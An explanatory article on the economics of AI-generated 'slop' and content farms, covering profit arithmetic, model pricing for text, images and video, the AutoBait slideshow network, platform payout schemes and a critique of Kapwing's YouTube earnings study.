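# Why AI-generated content keeps spreading though audiences dislike it: the economics of content farms and synthetic media

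## What content farms are and how generated content earns money

Generated content is text, images, audio or video made wholly or mostly by a generative AI model in response to a typed request. Since about 2022, producing it has become so cheap that people publish it in bulk on websites, social networks, video platforms and music services, and earn advertising money, platform payments and royalties when it attracts an audience. The supply keeps growing even though many viewers and listeners say they dislike the content.

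A content farm publishes large amounts of cheap material to attract views it can sell. In the late 2000s, companies such as Demand Media, which owned the how-to site eHow, paid freelance writers a few dollars an article to answer whatever people were typing into search engines, work that a generative AI model can now do.

Brown Brothers Media is a recent example. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes how the firm bought sites such as *VegOut*, *Silicon Canals* and *Space Daily* and filled them with AI articles credited to invented journalists with false credentials. Most of the visitors seem to have come from Google, whose news service often put these sites at the top of its "For You" tab, with many slight variations on the same story. The owners put their traffic at 50 million page views a month. By the end of September 2026, after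 the technology site Futurism published the investigation, the company had stopped publishing, at least for the time being.

### Generated content and AI slop

Most people know this material as AI slop. The programmer Simon Willison helped popularize the word. In *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, Willison (2024) compared slop with spam, noting that some promotional messages are not spam and "not all AI-generated content is slop". He used the word for content that is mindlessly generated and pushed on people who never asked for it. His example was an AI-written Microsoft travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank as a must-see attraction.

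Researchers have since looked for a more exact definition, without finding a sharp border. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, instead name three properties that typical slop has:

- Superficial competence means that the item has a polish that would take real skill to achieve without AI, with little substance, craft or wish to communicate underneath. A work memo with faultless grammar and nothing in it is one of their examples.
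- Asymmetric effort means that a simple prompt produces what would otherwise take far more work. The maker may still take some trouble, for instance by trying one prompt after another until the picture looks right.
- Mass producibility means that the maker can turn out such items in quantity, for a digital system that can carry them to a mass audience, even where each item suits only one viewer.

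They treat these as family resemblances, so an item can have more or less of each. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how ordinary people understand the term "slop", cites research on text which found that readers' judgements of slop are also a matter of degree.

Of the three properties, only superficial competence concerns quality. Effort and volume determine the cost of producing an item, so they matter most to the economics. For that purpose, AI slop is generated content that people mass-produce with little human effort, usually to earn money or attention. A song that a musician spends a month shaping with a model is generated content if the model made most of it, but it is not slop. Deni Ellis Béchard makes the same point in Scientific American, noting that museums have shown some AI work made under close human guidance. Software that recognises machine-made text or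 music cannot measure how much care went into it, so counts based on such software include all generated content, not just slop.

Francesco D'Isa, an Italian art curator, argues in an essay for The Philosophical Salon that slop is not new. He writes that most of what people have ever made was mediocre, and that the art we revere is the "surviving tip of an immense iceberg". Roman workshops turned out standard Aphrodites and Apollos to decorate villas. Painters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries sold wealthy travellers the same view of Venice over and over. Kommers and colleagues add that critics have a poor record of judging low culture. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed Norman Rockwell's pictures and the popular songs of Tin Pan Alley as kitsch. Rockwell now has a museum, and Americans call the songs the "Great American Songbook".

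This is a good reply to the claim that machines invented bad taste, but a weaker one to complaints about quantity. A Roman workshop needed a carver for every statue of Apollo, so wages limited how many bad ones anyone could afford to make. D'Isa grants that AI speeds up an overproduction that was already under way, and that acceleration is what needs an economic explanation.

### Who pays for free content

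Advertisers, platforms and music services pay publishers of free content for their audience's attention. In the simplest case, an advertiser pays each time an advert is shown, whatever the reader thinks of the page. A reader who follows a headline, sees that the article is worthless and leaves after ten seconds may already have earned the farm money.

CPM is the price an advertiser pays for a thousand showings of an advert. RPM is the money a publisher or creator receives per thousand views of a page or video. The two differ because one page can carry several adverts, some advert slots go unsold, and the companies between advertiser and publisher keep a share of the money.

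Suppose a page has five advert slots, four of which find a buyer at a CPM of $2. A thousand views of the page then produce 4,000 showings, for which advertisers pay $8. If the companies in between keep a quarter, the publisher receives $6, which is its RPM. A publisher can raise its RPM by crowding more adverts onto the page, without improving the article. People in the trade call a website a made-for-advertising (MFA) site if it exists to show as many adverts as possible and its content serves only to attract visits.

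Generated content earns money by four main routes:

- Website adverts: a publisher sells space on its pages, usually through programmatic advertising, the automated buying and selling of advert slots by auction while a page loads.
- Payout programmes: a platform pays creators according to the views or engagement that their posts attract.
- Streaming royalties: a music service shares out a fixed sum, the royalty pool, among tracks in proportion to their streams.
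- Sales: a publisher sells books, goods or courses, using generated content either as the product itself or as the bait that brings in customers.

Respectable companies come to fund hoaxes through advertising. NewsGuard (2026), which rates the reliability of news sites, describes an October 2025 article on a site named "News 24". The article claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed at half-time. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. The page carried adverts for Expedia, AT&T and Skechers, among others.

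The best-known example of platform payouts is on Facebook. Jason Koebler of the news site 404 Media traced much of the generated imagery there to people in countries such as India and the Philippines who wanted money from Facebook's Creator Bonus Program. According to the summary in Willison's collection *41 posts tagged "slop"*, they got the idea from YouTube influencers who offer get-rich-quick advice. Generated images can also earn money through sales. Online sellers have used generated pictures of flowers to sell seeds for plants that do not exist.

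### The profit equation

One equation covers all these routes:

profit = n × (r × V / 1000 − c − a)

Here n is the number of items the operator publishes, and V is the average number of views per item. r is the revenue per thousand views, which for adverts is the RPM. For royalties, V counts streams, and for sales, r is what the operator makes from the customers among each thousand viewers. c is the cost of making one item, and a is the cost of finding viewers for it. a can be close to zero when a search engine or a recommendation system (the software that chooses what each user sees next) sends people for free, and it rises when the operator has to buy adverts for its own pages.

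The equation also separates three quantities that people often confuse: the number of items published (n), the attention they receive (n × V), and the money they bring in (n × V × r / 1000). A large number of uploads can receive very little attention. In music streaming, for example, generated tracks make up a far larger share of uploads than of listening.

An item covers its cost when V reaches 1000 × (c + a) / r. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reports on a network that the advertising-verification company DoubleVerify named AutoBait, whose operators spent less than $2.25 on each article page and covered their sites in banner adverts. If c is $2.25, visitors arrive free and the RPM is still the invented $6, each page needs an average of 375 views to break even. Publishing more pages multiplies the profit or loss per page, so an operator with 10,000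 pages makes $7,500 if they average 500 views each and loses $4,500 if they average 300.

If the article had cost $300 to commission from a writer, it would need 50,000 views at the same RPM, and a publisher would lose money covering a subject that interests only 2,000 people. At $2.25, that subject is worth covering. Kommers and colleagues base their explanation of slop on this change. They argue that people want more content than humans can supply, in the sense that for any one person there is material they would happily consume but nobody makes because the audience is too small to repay the cost. Economists call the balance between the cost of variety and its benefit to consumers optimum product diversity. Cheap generation shifts that balance, and the new content doesn't have to be good for people to consume it, because it costs them almost nothing either.

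There are two problems with this. First, *Defective, Amplified, Contested* reports other scholars' objection that it neglects hidden social costs, threats to privacy and the erosion of creative communities. The profit equation leaves these out because the operator does not bear them. Second, V counts views, and a view is poor evidence that someone wanted the content. A thousand people tricked by a false headline into opening a page are worth as much to the farm as a thousand who were looking for it. So a profitable item shows that its maker obtained attention for less than the attention sold for, but not that anyone was glad to see the item.

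Audience dislike can reduce profit only by changing one of these terms, most obviously V, if people stop clicking. A platform can change three of them: it can lower n by removing items or banning accounts, lower V by showing items to fewer people, and cut r to zero on its own service by demonetising items, which means leaving them online but no longer paying for them.

### How many content farms there are

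Journalists most often cite NewsGuard's count. *Rise of the Newsbots* (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023) listed 49 sites on 1 May 2023 that seemed to be produced almost entirely by AI software. Five weeks later NewsGuard (2023) had counted 150. The total was 1,121 in November 2024, according to NewsGuard's *Watch Out*, and 3,006 in March 2026, across 16 languages.

To enter the list a site has to meet four criteria, which Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, set out as follows:

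- There is clear evidence that AI produces a substantial portion of the content.
- There is strong evidence that the site publishes it without significant human oversight, for example because several articles contain a chatbot's error messages.
- An average reader could take the site for the work of human journalists.
- The site does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

NewsGuard's press release of the same month gives the same total of 3,006 sites but lists only three criteria, omitting the one about human oversight. A site whose editor checks every AI-written article but doesn't disclose the use of AI would therefore be a content farm by the press release's criteria but not by the tracker's. The press release also says that detection software from Pangram Labs now flags the sites and analysts then remove the false positives.

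In March NewsGuard put the growth at 300 to 500 new sites a month. Some of that may reflect better detection, since the figure came with the launch of the new detection system. It also looks high compared with later growth. Cuarto Poder's *Hay 3 mil 800 sitios de noticias creados con IA*, citing the Italian news agency ANSA, reported that the total had passed 3,800 by July 2026, which works out at about 200 new sites a month. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it licenses the list to advertisers who want to keep their adverts off such sites. Still, the total rose from 49 to more than 3,800 in a little over three years, which is too steep a rise for better detection alone to explain.

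The list covers only news and information sites, so it leaves out other kinds, such as recipe sites. Spot and Web's *La pubblicità alimenta migliaia di siti creati con l'AI* (2026) reports that an investigation by DecryptAds linked more than 2,100 recipe sites to networks that publish generated content and depend on programmatic adverts for income. The list also excludes sites that clearly disclose their automation, because they fail the fourth criterion. One example is WeNews, an Italian outlet that describes itself as a real-time news service without editors. Finally, a count of sites doesn't show how many people read them or what share of advertising spending reaches them.

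Some content farms are run to persuade people rather than to make money in the ordinary way, so the profit equation does not describe them. NewsGuard ties 358 farms to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that presents its sites as local newspapers. The equation also does not describe The Wire by Acutus, a site that an investigator linked to a public relations firm. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that the site published 94 articles, nearly all favouring causes and companies the firm represented, and attracted almost no readers.

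Counts of generated news sites depend heavily on the method used to find them. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) profiles the journalist Jean-Marc Manach, who began in 2024 by following up Google Alerts that led to news sites with non-existent reporters. He has now identified more than 15,000 generated news sites in French alone, about five times NewsGuard's March total for all languages. Fewer than 300 operators run most of them. Operators are a better unit than sites for studying the economics, because a new domain costs a few dollars and an operator who loses one site can put the same articles on another.

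## What it costs to make generated content

In the profit equation, c is the cost of making one item. For generated content, c starts with the model maker's published fee. The prices here are list prices as of December 2026 for developers, who connect a model to their own software and pay for what they use. This suits an operator publishing thousands of items, because nobody has to type each request into a chat window.

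### Text

Model makers charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes as a single unit. Short words are often one token and longer words several. According to Puter's *Claude API Pricing*, a guide for developers, a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of an English word. A 1,000-word article is therefore about 1,300 tokens.

OpenAI sells its GPT-6 model in three versions. The middle one, GPT-6 Sol, costs $10 per million output tokens, which are the tokens the model writes:

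1,300 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.013, or 1.3 cents

The customer also pays for input text, but at $2 per million tokens, a 500-word brief adds only about a tenth of a cent. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest version, writes the same article for 0.065 cents, or roughly 1,500 articles for a dollar. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, writes it for 6.5 cents.

Some articles cost more than this. Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the customer pays for that reasoning at the output rate. If GPT-6 Sol writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning before the 1,300-token article, the price rises from 1.3 cents to 5.3 cents. OpenAI also charges one cent for each web search the model makes, plus the cost of reading the results. Checking two facts online therefore costs more than the 1.3 cents for writing the article, so an operator who only wants a page to put adverts on has a reason to skip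 the checking.

If a Demand Media freelancer earned $3 for an article, the same fee would now buy about 230 articles from GPT-6 Sol or 4,600 from GPT-6 Luna. Unlike the token price, the freelancer's fee also paid for a person who would probably notice if the assignment made no sense.

The cheapest AI models for generating text keep getting cheaper. According to *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, OpenAI lowered the price of its previous Luna model to $1.20 per million output tokens from 30 July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) put the cut at roughly 80% and reported that cheaper Chinese models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. The new Luna costs $0.50 per million. Together, the two changes reduced the cost of generating text for 10,000 articles by more than 90%, from about $78 to $6.50. That saves less than a cent per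 article, which is too little to affect the decision to publish.

Prices also go up. Google's Gemini 4 Argon cost $10 per million output tokens until a promotion ended at the end of November 2026 and the price doubled, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. That raised the cost of generating a 1,000-word article from 1.3 cents to 2.6. Operators who don't want to pay more can use an older model. Google lets developers use several of its older text models for free, within request limits, and in return uses what they submit to improve its products.

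### Pictures, narration and songs

Generating an image now costs more than generating a thousand words of text. Google Cloud charges 2 cents for an image from its Imagen 4 Fast model, and 24 cents for a very large one from Gemini 3 Pro Image. Customers who send requests in batches and wait for the results get a discount, usually half. At Google's batch rate, an image from its cheapest current model costs 1.7 cents, still more than the article from GPT-6 Sol.

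Narration is even cheaper. Google charges about 0.2 cents for ten seconds of synthetic speech, so narrating a ten-minute script costs 13.5 cents. That price will double on 1 January 2027, when another promotion ends.

Google charges 8 cents for a full song from its Lyria 3.5 model. Other services, such as Suno and Udio, sell monthly subscriptions, so the cost per song depends on how many the subscriber makes. On a hypothetical $10 plan that allows 500 songs a month, someone who makes all 500 pays 2 cents a song, while someone who makes only one pays $10 for it. Each additional song is free until the allowance runs out, so subscribers who hope to earn royalties have reason to use all of it and upload the results.

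### Video

Companies that sell AI video generation charge by the second, at rates that depend on the resolution and whether the clip has sound. A 30-second clip costs between about 70 cents and $18.

| Model | Quality | Per second | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 360p, with sound | $0.023 | $0.70 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | 720p, silent | $0.03 | $0.90 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | 720p, with sound | $0.05 | $1.50 |
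| Grok Imagine Video | 720p | $0.07 | $2.10 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | 1080p | $0.25 | $7.50 |
| Veo 3.1 | 4K, with sound | $0.60 | $18.00 |

The Gemini and Veo prices come from Google Cloud. Google charges for Gemini Omni by the token, so its per-second price is calculated from 1,931 tokens per second of video at $12 per million tokens. The Grok prices come from xAI's *grok-imagine-video* and *grok-imagine-video-1.5*. Price comparisons need to account for resolution. invideo's *AI Video Model Pricing (Aug 2026)* (2026) lists the newer Grok model at $0.08 a second for video up to 1080p, but xAI charges that price only for 480p. The invideo comparison also lists OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro at $0.70 a second, though OpenAI planned to withdraw that model from developers on 24 September 2026.

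Video prices have also fallen, by enough to affect whether a clip makes money. Neowin's *Google Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast models get a price cut* reports that Google reduced Veo 3 from $0.75 to $0.40 a second when the model left testing, which cut the cost of a 30-second clip from $22.50 to $12. At $1 in revenue per 1,000 views, the clip would need 12,000 views instead of 22,500 to cover its generation cost.

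The same sum for the other formats, at the standard prices above and the same RPM, shows how far apart they are:

| Item | Cheapest | Dearest | Views needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-word article | 0.065 cents | 6.5 cents | 1 to 65 |
| Picture | 2 cents | 24 cents | 20 to 240 |
| Song | 8 cents | 8 cents | 80 |
| 30-second video | 70 cents | $18 | 700 to 18,000 |

Real revenue per thousand views differs a lot between websites, video platforms and music services, so the last column is only a common basis for comparison. But it does show that high-quality video is the only format in which production still costs enough to stop people from publishing. All of these figures are based on the first attempt being good enough. An operator who keeps one clip in three pays three times the list price for each published clip.

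Making a video mostly from still pictures costs much less than generating all of it as video. Ten minutes of silent 720p video from Veo 3.1 Lite costs $18. Sixty pictures from Imagen 4 Fast, each shown for ten seconds, fill the same time for $1.20. Narration adds 13.5 cents and a script 2 cents, for a total of about $1.36.

### Fixed and marginal costs

All these prices are marginal costs, meaning what it costs to make one more item. An operator also has fixed costs, which stay the same however many items come out: writing the prompts and page templates, setting up accounts, registering domain names, and building the software that joins everything together. The profit equation left these out. If F is the total fixed cost, the average cost of an item is:

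average cost = c + F / n

Suppose an operator spends 40 hours on templates and prompts, at $25 an hour, and registers 200 domain names at $10 each. The fixed cost F is $3,000. That comes to $30 per article for 100 articles and 30 cents per article for 10,000, which is still about 23 times the price of generating an article with GPT-6 Sol. When generation is this cheap, an operator can reduce the average cost much further by publishing more articles than by switching to a cheaper model.

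Choosing what to publish can be a marginal or a fixed cost. If a person picks each topic and reads each article, their time is a large marginal cost. Two minutes of work per article at $15 an hour costs 50 cents, nearly 40 times the price of the text. For 10,000 articles, the person would cost $5,000 and the model $130. Operators can make the choice a fixed cost by writing a rule once, such as "copy whatever is trending in search", or remove the cost by publishing everything unread. This helps to explain why NewsGuard finds chatbots' error messages in published articles, since catching them would cost more than writing the articles did.

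Fixed costs can also recur. When a platform closes an account or advertisers block a website, the operator has to pay for a replacement. The operator keeps the articles but loses the account's followers and the site's standing with search engines.

### AutoBait

Outsiders can estimate the costs of one real business, AutoBait, because it left enough of its workings in public. AutoBait is a network of slideshow sites whose pages cost less than $2.25 each. *Inside an AI Slop Factory* (Nagornov, Geles and Bader, 2026), written by three members of DoubleVerify's fraud laboratory, describes more than 200 sites that look like independent lifestyle blogs but carry the same generated articles and pictures. As the operators rushed to expand, they left their production system, including its prompts, in the sites' JavaScript code, which any visitor can read.

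The system uses a template with blanks for the title, the length of the summary and the number of slides. A language model first writes a summary that promises shocking or little-known facts, then writes the slides, each with a headline of four to seven words and a paragraph of 50 to 70 words. The operators wanted the five to ten most sensational slides first, and headlines as literal as "A sore that won't heal".

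Next, the language model writes a description of a photograph for each slide, and an image model called FLUX1.1 [pro] turns the description into a picture. Under the operators' instructions, a rash or swelling should fill at least 60% of the frame. Any person should be a woman aged 30 or over, with messy hair and no smile, unless the article calls for someone else. Every picture should look like a phone snapshot, and the operators explicitly stated that it must not look AI-generated.

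Two more templates, each producing a 100-question quiz, contain uncorrected mistakes. The trivia template calls for a correct answer to each of the 100 questions, then for exactly three correct answers in total. The personality template calls for two possible results in one sentence and three in another. An operator who read the output would have corrected these mistakes, so they suggest how little time went into even the templates, which only have to be written once.

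Nagornov and colleagues put the cost at 4 cents a slide and found articles of up to 56 slides. Each slide can hold eight adverts. PPC Land, a news site for the advertising trade, treats the 4 cents as the price of the picture alone. The token arithmetic supports that reading, since the text for 56 slides is about 3,400 words, or 4,500 tokens, and would cost only 4.5 cents at GPT-6 Sol's price. For the longest articles, if each thousand showings of an advert brings the operator $1 after everyone else has taken a share:

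- Pictures: 56 × $0.04 = $2.24
- Advert slots: 56 × 8 = 448
- Income from one complete read: 448 × $1 / 1,000 = $0.448, or about 45 cents
- Complete reads needed to repay the article: $2.24 / $0.448 = 5

Five readers is a remarkably low bar, and Nagornov and colleagues describe the income beyond that point as "pure margin". The $1 is only an illustration, though, and the sum assumes that people read to the end. Few readers are likely to click through 56 slides about moles and itchy spots. Each slide that a reader does see earns 0.8 cents, so the number of readers needed is 280 divided by the average number of slides they view:

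| Average slides viewed | Income per reader | Readers needed to repay $2.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 44.8 cents | 5 |
| 10 | 8 cents | 28 |
| 5 | 4 cents | 56 |
| 1 | 0.8 cents | 280 |

Two other omissions have opposite effects. The adverts refresh every few seconds, so a reader who stays on a slide while its adverts change twice produces 24 showings instead of eight and earns the operator three times as much. But some slots go unsold, and if half do, the operator needs twice as many readers to earn the same amount.

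The network's figures are less impressive than those for a single page. DoubleVerify attributes tens of millions of ad impressions to AutoBait. At $1 per thousand, 30 million impressions would have earned the network $30,000, or about $150 a site. The same $30,000 would pay for the pictures in roughly 13,400 full-length articles. Nagornov and colleagues say that a network of this kind can produce tens of thousands of pages a month. If each page were new and 56 slides long, the pictures would cost more than the ads had brought in.

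The operators probably avoided this by making shorter articles and reusing them. An article that appears on all 200 sites costs about 1.1 cents per copy. Copying articles is another way to spread costs over more pages, and it doesn't require AI.

DoubleVerify has an interest in making such networks look dangerous. The page that describes AutoBait also advertises AI SlopStopper, the company's product for keeping adverts off sites like these. PPC Land notes that a class action from May 2025 accuses DoubleVerify of misrepresenting how well it detects bots, and that a lawsuit from December 2025 accuses its executives of misleading investors. Neither concerns AutoBait. The evidence about production is still fairly strong, because the researchers published the prompts and anyone can see what the operators wanted, but we have only DoubleVerify's word for the number of showings.

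### The cost of finding readers

The calculations so far leave out the cost of attracting visitors. Many sites of this type buy visitors by placing adverts elsewhere, and this affects the business far more than the price of pictures or tokens.

A reader who views ten of AutoBait's slides brings in 8 cents. If the operator paid 5 cents to attract that reader, 3 cents remain, and the article needs 75 readers to cover the cost of its pictures, instead of the 28 it would need if attracting readers were free. If the operator paid 10 cents, it loses 2 cents on each reader, so more readers increase the loss, even if the pictures are free.

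The more people open the article, the more the operator spends on visitors relative to pictures. If 10,000 people open it at a cost of 5 cents each, the operator spends $500 on visitors and $2.24 on pictures, and earns $800. Halving the price of the pictures would add $1.12 to the profit, while paying one cent less for each visitor would add $100.

Operators don't pay for visitors who come from a search engine or a recommendation system, but they can't get more of them on demand. Anyone can now make 10,000 articles in a day, while the number of people with time to read them has not grown to match. With production this cheap, finding readers is the limiting cost for everything except high-quality video.

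AutoBait's operators seem to have understood that an old domain name comes with a history and some of its former traffic, which a new one lacks. Axios reports that many of the sites carried legitimate content until their previous owners let the registrations lapse. One was connected to a financial blogger who had died.

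## Why flooding a platform pays when most items fail

Social platforms send viewers to items for free, but most items get few viewers and an occasional one gets millions. Flooding a platform means publishing enough items that some become hits. Whether that makes money depends on how much the platform pays per view.

### What platforms pay

To earn advertising money on YouTube, a channel needs 1,000 subscribers, plus either 4,000 hours of watch time on its longer videos in a year or 10 million views of its Shorts (short videos that viewers scroll through in a feed) in 90 days. YouTube's software and human reviewers then check the whole channel, which typically takes about a month. On 1 February 2027, YouTube will double both viewing thresholds for new channels.

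Adverts on Shorts run between videos and aren't tied to any one of them, so YouTube pools the advertising money from each country, sets some aside for music licences, and divides the rest among paid creators by their share of the views. Each creator keeps 45% of their allotment. In YouTube's hypothetical example, adverts bring in £100,000 from 100 million views, and £10,000 goes on music licences. A creator with 1 million of those views is allotted £900 and receives £405, or about 40p per thousand views.

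Real rates are lower. Six creators interviewed for Digiday's *How YouTube Shorts revenue compares to long-form video revenue for creators* all earned less than 20 cents per thousand views on Shorts, compared with averages of $3 to $6 on long videos, which can each carry several adverts. One of them, who covers the card game Magic: The Gathering, earned about $5.50 on videos of 20 to 30 minutes and 18 cents on Shorts. AIR Media-Tech's *YouTube Monetization Requirements 2027* reports a similar ratio across 274 channels, with Shorts paying 3% to 14% of the long-video rate.

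TikTok pays adults with at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days, and only for videos longer than a minute, according to TikTok's *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program* (2024). A view counts only if it comes from the main "For You" feed, lasts more than five seconds and isn't a repeat, according to Backstage's *6 Ways to Cash in With TikTok's Creator Rewards Program*. The rate is higher than on Shorts. Everything-PR's *TikTok vs Reels vs Shorts* (2026) puts it at 40 cents to $1 per thousand qualified views, while TheWrap's *Shortform Creators Aren't Making As Much As You Think* puts it at about 10 cents to $1, plus bonuses that creators find hard to predict.

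The one-minute minimum also raises the cost of a clip. At Google's price of 5 cents a second for video with sound, 60 seconds cost $3, while a ten-second Short costs 50 cents. An operator can instead narrate over six still pictures for about 14 cents a minute.

Facebook pays creators for videos, photos and text posts, but only by invitation. It does not pay for repeat views, views shorter than five seconds or videos shorter than ten seconds, according to Meta's *New tips to help you earn on Facebook Content Monetization* (2026). Meta publishes no standard rate, but according to its *Creator Fast Track* (2026), Facebook paid creators nearly $3 billion in 2025, 35% more than the year before. Of that total, 60% went to Reels, Facebook's name for videos of any length.

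Meta also guarantees three months of pay to newcomers who have a following elsewhere. Someone with 100,000 followers on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube gets $1,000 a month, and someone with more than a million gets $3,000. The Next Web's *Facebook will pay TikTok and YouTube creators up to $3,000 a month* reports that they must post at least 15 Reels a month and may use AI-generated material if it is their own. At the lower rate, that is up to $67 a Reel, whether or not anyone watches it.

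X changed its payment scheme in September 2026. According to X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, users can join the new scheme only if they pay for a Premium subscription, have 500 verified followers, and have had their posts shown 500,000 times to verified users in 90 days. X pays only when a Premium subscriber sees at least half of a post in the home feed, and it excludes posts made or published by automated means. Like Meta, X does not state its rate.

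Operators tend to flood a platform with whatever it pays for. An earlier version of X's scheme also paid for replies, and Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said about half of reply spam came from people gaming the payments in Telegram groups. PPC Land reported this when X stopped counting replies in early 2026.

For a million views, all of which qualify, the reported rates work out as follows:

| Format | Per thousand views | Per million views | Views needed to repay $1 |
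|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, long video | $3 to $6 | $3,000 to $6,000 | 167 to 333 |
| TikTok, over a minute | $0.40 to $1 | $400 to $1,000 | 1,000 to 2,500 |
| YouTube Shorts (Digiday) | under $0.20 | under $200 | over 5,000 |
| YouTube Shorts (Everything-PR) | $0.03 to $0.10 | $30 to $100 | 10,000 to 33,000 |
| Instagram Reels | no share of advertising | none | not applicable |

The two rows for Shorts may differ because of where the viewers live. TheWrap notes that views from English-speaking countries are worth more, and a worldwide average would include many views from elsewhere. The calculations below use 20 cents, which is probably generous for generated clips.

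### The arithmetic of many tries

A clip that costs $1 to make and earns 20 cents per thousand views needs 5,000 views to break even. Most clips may never reach that number. But one clip with 5 million views earns $1,000, which covers the cost of making 1,000 clips, even if the other 999 get no views.

If H is the number of views a hit receives, and every other clip earns nothing, the share of clips that must become hits is:

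break-even success rate = 1000 × c / (r × H)

With r at 20 cents and H at 5 million, a hit is worth $1,000, and the rate depends only on the cost of a clip:

| Clip | Cost | Hits needed |
|---|---|---|
| One minute of narrated still pictures | 14 cents | 1 in 7,100 |
| Cheap generated video | $1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30 seconds of 4K generated video | $18 | 1 in 56 |
| Video by a small film crew (invented price) | $500 | 1 in 2 |

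The film crew needs a hit half the time, so it will plan each video carefully. Care is harder to justify at $1 a clip. Spending 50 cents on editing raises the clip's cost by half, so the editing pays only if it makes a hit at least 50% more likely. On the $500 video, the same 50 cents pays for itself if the chance of a hit rises from 50% to 50.05%. As c falls, the operator earns more by spending money on another attempt than on improving an item.

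Volume also makes the income more reliable. Suppose each clip costs 50 cents and has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a hit that earns $1,000. On average, the operator doubles the money. But an amateur who makes 100 clips has a 90% chance of getting no hit and losing the whole $50. For a content farm with the same odds on each clip, the chance of a loss is 37% at 1,000 clips and 3% at 10,000.

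In 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms*, Koebler compares flooding a platform to a brute force attack, in which a hacker's software guesses a PIN by trying 0000, then 0001, and so on until one works. He argues that slop is aimed at the algorithms behind social media and search, not people. His main example is a generated video of a creature that turns into a spider and then a giraffe in a shopping mall, which had 362 million views. Accounts that post such clips often do so several times a day.

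The comparison with guessing a PIN explains why a method that nearly always fails can still make sense, but it fits less well in two respects. First, whether a PIN works doesn't depend on anyone's taste, whereas a recommendation system relies largely on how people react, so some of those 362 million views came from people who kept watching. Second, a wrong PIN gives no clue to the right one, whereas operators who guess at random until a clip succeeds can then make more like it. On one of YouTube's biggest slop channels, many of the more than 500 videos are variations on the same scene with a monkey.

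High view counts also don't guarantee income. At the Shorts rate, 362 million views would earn about $72,000. Instagram doesn't share advertising revenue from Reels with creators, so a video with that many views there may earn its maker nothing directly.

Entry thresholds make the first attempts more expensive. A new channel that relies on Shorts has to reach 10 million views in 90 days before it can apply for a share of the advertising money. If one clip in 1,000 gets 5 million views, the channel needs about 2,000 clips, or 22 a day, which cost $2,000 at $1 each. In the meantime, YouTube may show adverts around those clips without sharing the revenue.

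Operators can also spread their attempts over several accounts so that losing one doesn't end the business. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of more than two dozen channels that imitate news reports, using synthetic presenters and sometimes inventing events. The channels share duplicated content and post in synchronised patterns. They differ greatly in size, as one would expect if the operators couldn't tell beforehand which would succeed.

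Some people earn money from generated video without flooding a platform. Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a computer science student in the Philippines, makes one or two clips a day about a kitten and its father, and spends an hour or two on each. According to MPR News' *‘AI slop’ videos may be annoying, but they’re racking up views*, his videos have had nearly 500 million views, and in his best month he made $9,000, or between $145 and $290 a clip. He credits that month to adding characters from "Italian brainrot", a popular series of generated memes, so he too copied something that was already working.

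### Kapwing's study of YouTube

The most widely quoted figures on the earnings of slop come from the *AI Slop Report* by Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing tools. The report identified AI slop channels by hand among the 100 top trending YouTube channels in every country, then took their views, subscribers and estimated yearly income from Social Blade, a site that tracks social media accounts. The data are from October 2025.

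*Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026) reports that 278 of 15,000 top YouTube channels, fewer than 2%, published only AI-generated videos. Together, those 278 channels had 221 million subscribers and more than 63 billion views, an average of about 227 million views each. Kapwing estimated their combined income at about $117 million a year.

Kapwing's revenue estimate is doubtful. At 20 cents per thousand views, 63 billion views would earn $12.6 million, about a ninth of that estimate. At Everything-PR's rates for Shorts, they would earn between $1.9 million and $6.3 million.

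The difference comes from the rate per thousand views. Dividing $117 million by 63 billion views gives $1.86 per thousand, and the figures for individual channels imply much the same. Kapwing credits the Indian channel Bandar Apna Dost with 2.07 billion views and $4.25 million a year, or $2.05 per thousand. Social Blade has no access to what YouTube pays a channel, so it estimates a range from the number of views, and Kapwing took the midpoint.

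A rate of $1.86 per thousand views would be reasonable if enough of the views were on long videos, but Kapwing doesn't report the split between long videos and Shorts. If long videos pay $3 per thousand views and Shorts pay 20 cents, long videos would need 59% of the views to produce $117 million, or 29% if they pay $6. Those are the rates Digiday gives for established creators, and a channel with most of its audience in poorer countries would earn less. Kapwing says only that channels may be making millions "if they're monetizing their views", and some may not be in YouTube's payout programme.

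The true total could therefore range from a few million dollars to close to Kapwing's figure, depending mostly on whether the views came from Shorts or long videos. For example, the war channels DFRLab studied had nearly two billion views, which would be worth about $400,000 as Shorts and $6 million as long videos at $3 per thousand views.

Even by the low estimate, the biggest channels are very good businesses. At the Shorts rate, Bandar Apna Dost's views are worth about $414,000, or roughly $800 for each of its 500 or so videos. The South Korean channel Three Minutes Wisdom, which shows cute pets defeating wild animals, had 2.02 billion views from only 140 videos, worth about $2,900 a video at the same rate.

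But Kapwing looked only at channels that were already among the 100 top trending ones in some country, so its sample contains no failures, a problem called survivorship bias. At the Shorts rate, the 278 channels earned an average of about $45,000. If another 99 channels had earned nothing for every one that reached the list, the average over all of them would be $450. Nobody knows the real number of failures, so the study can't be used to predict what a newcomer would earn.

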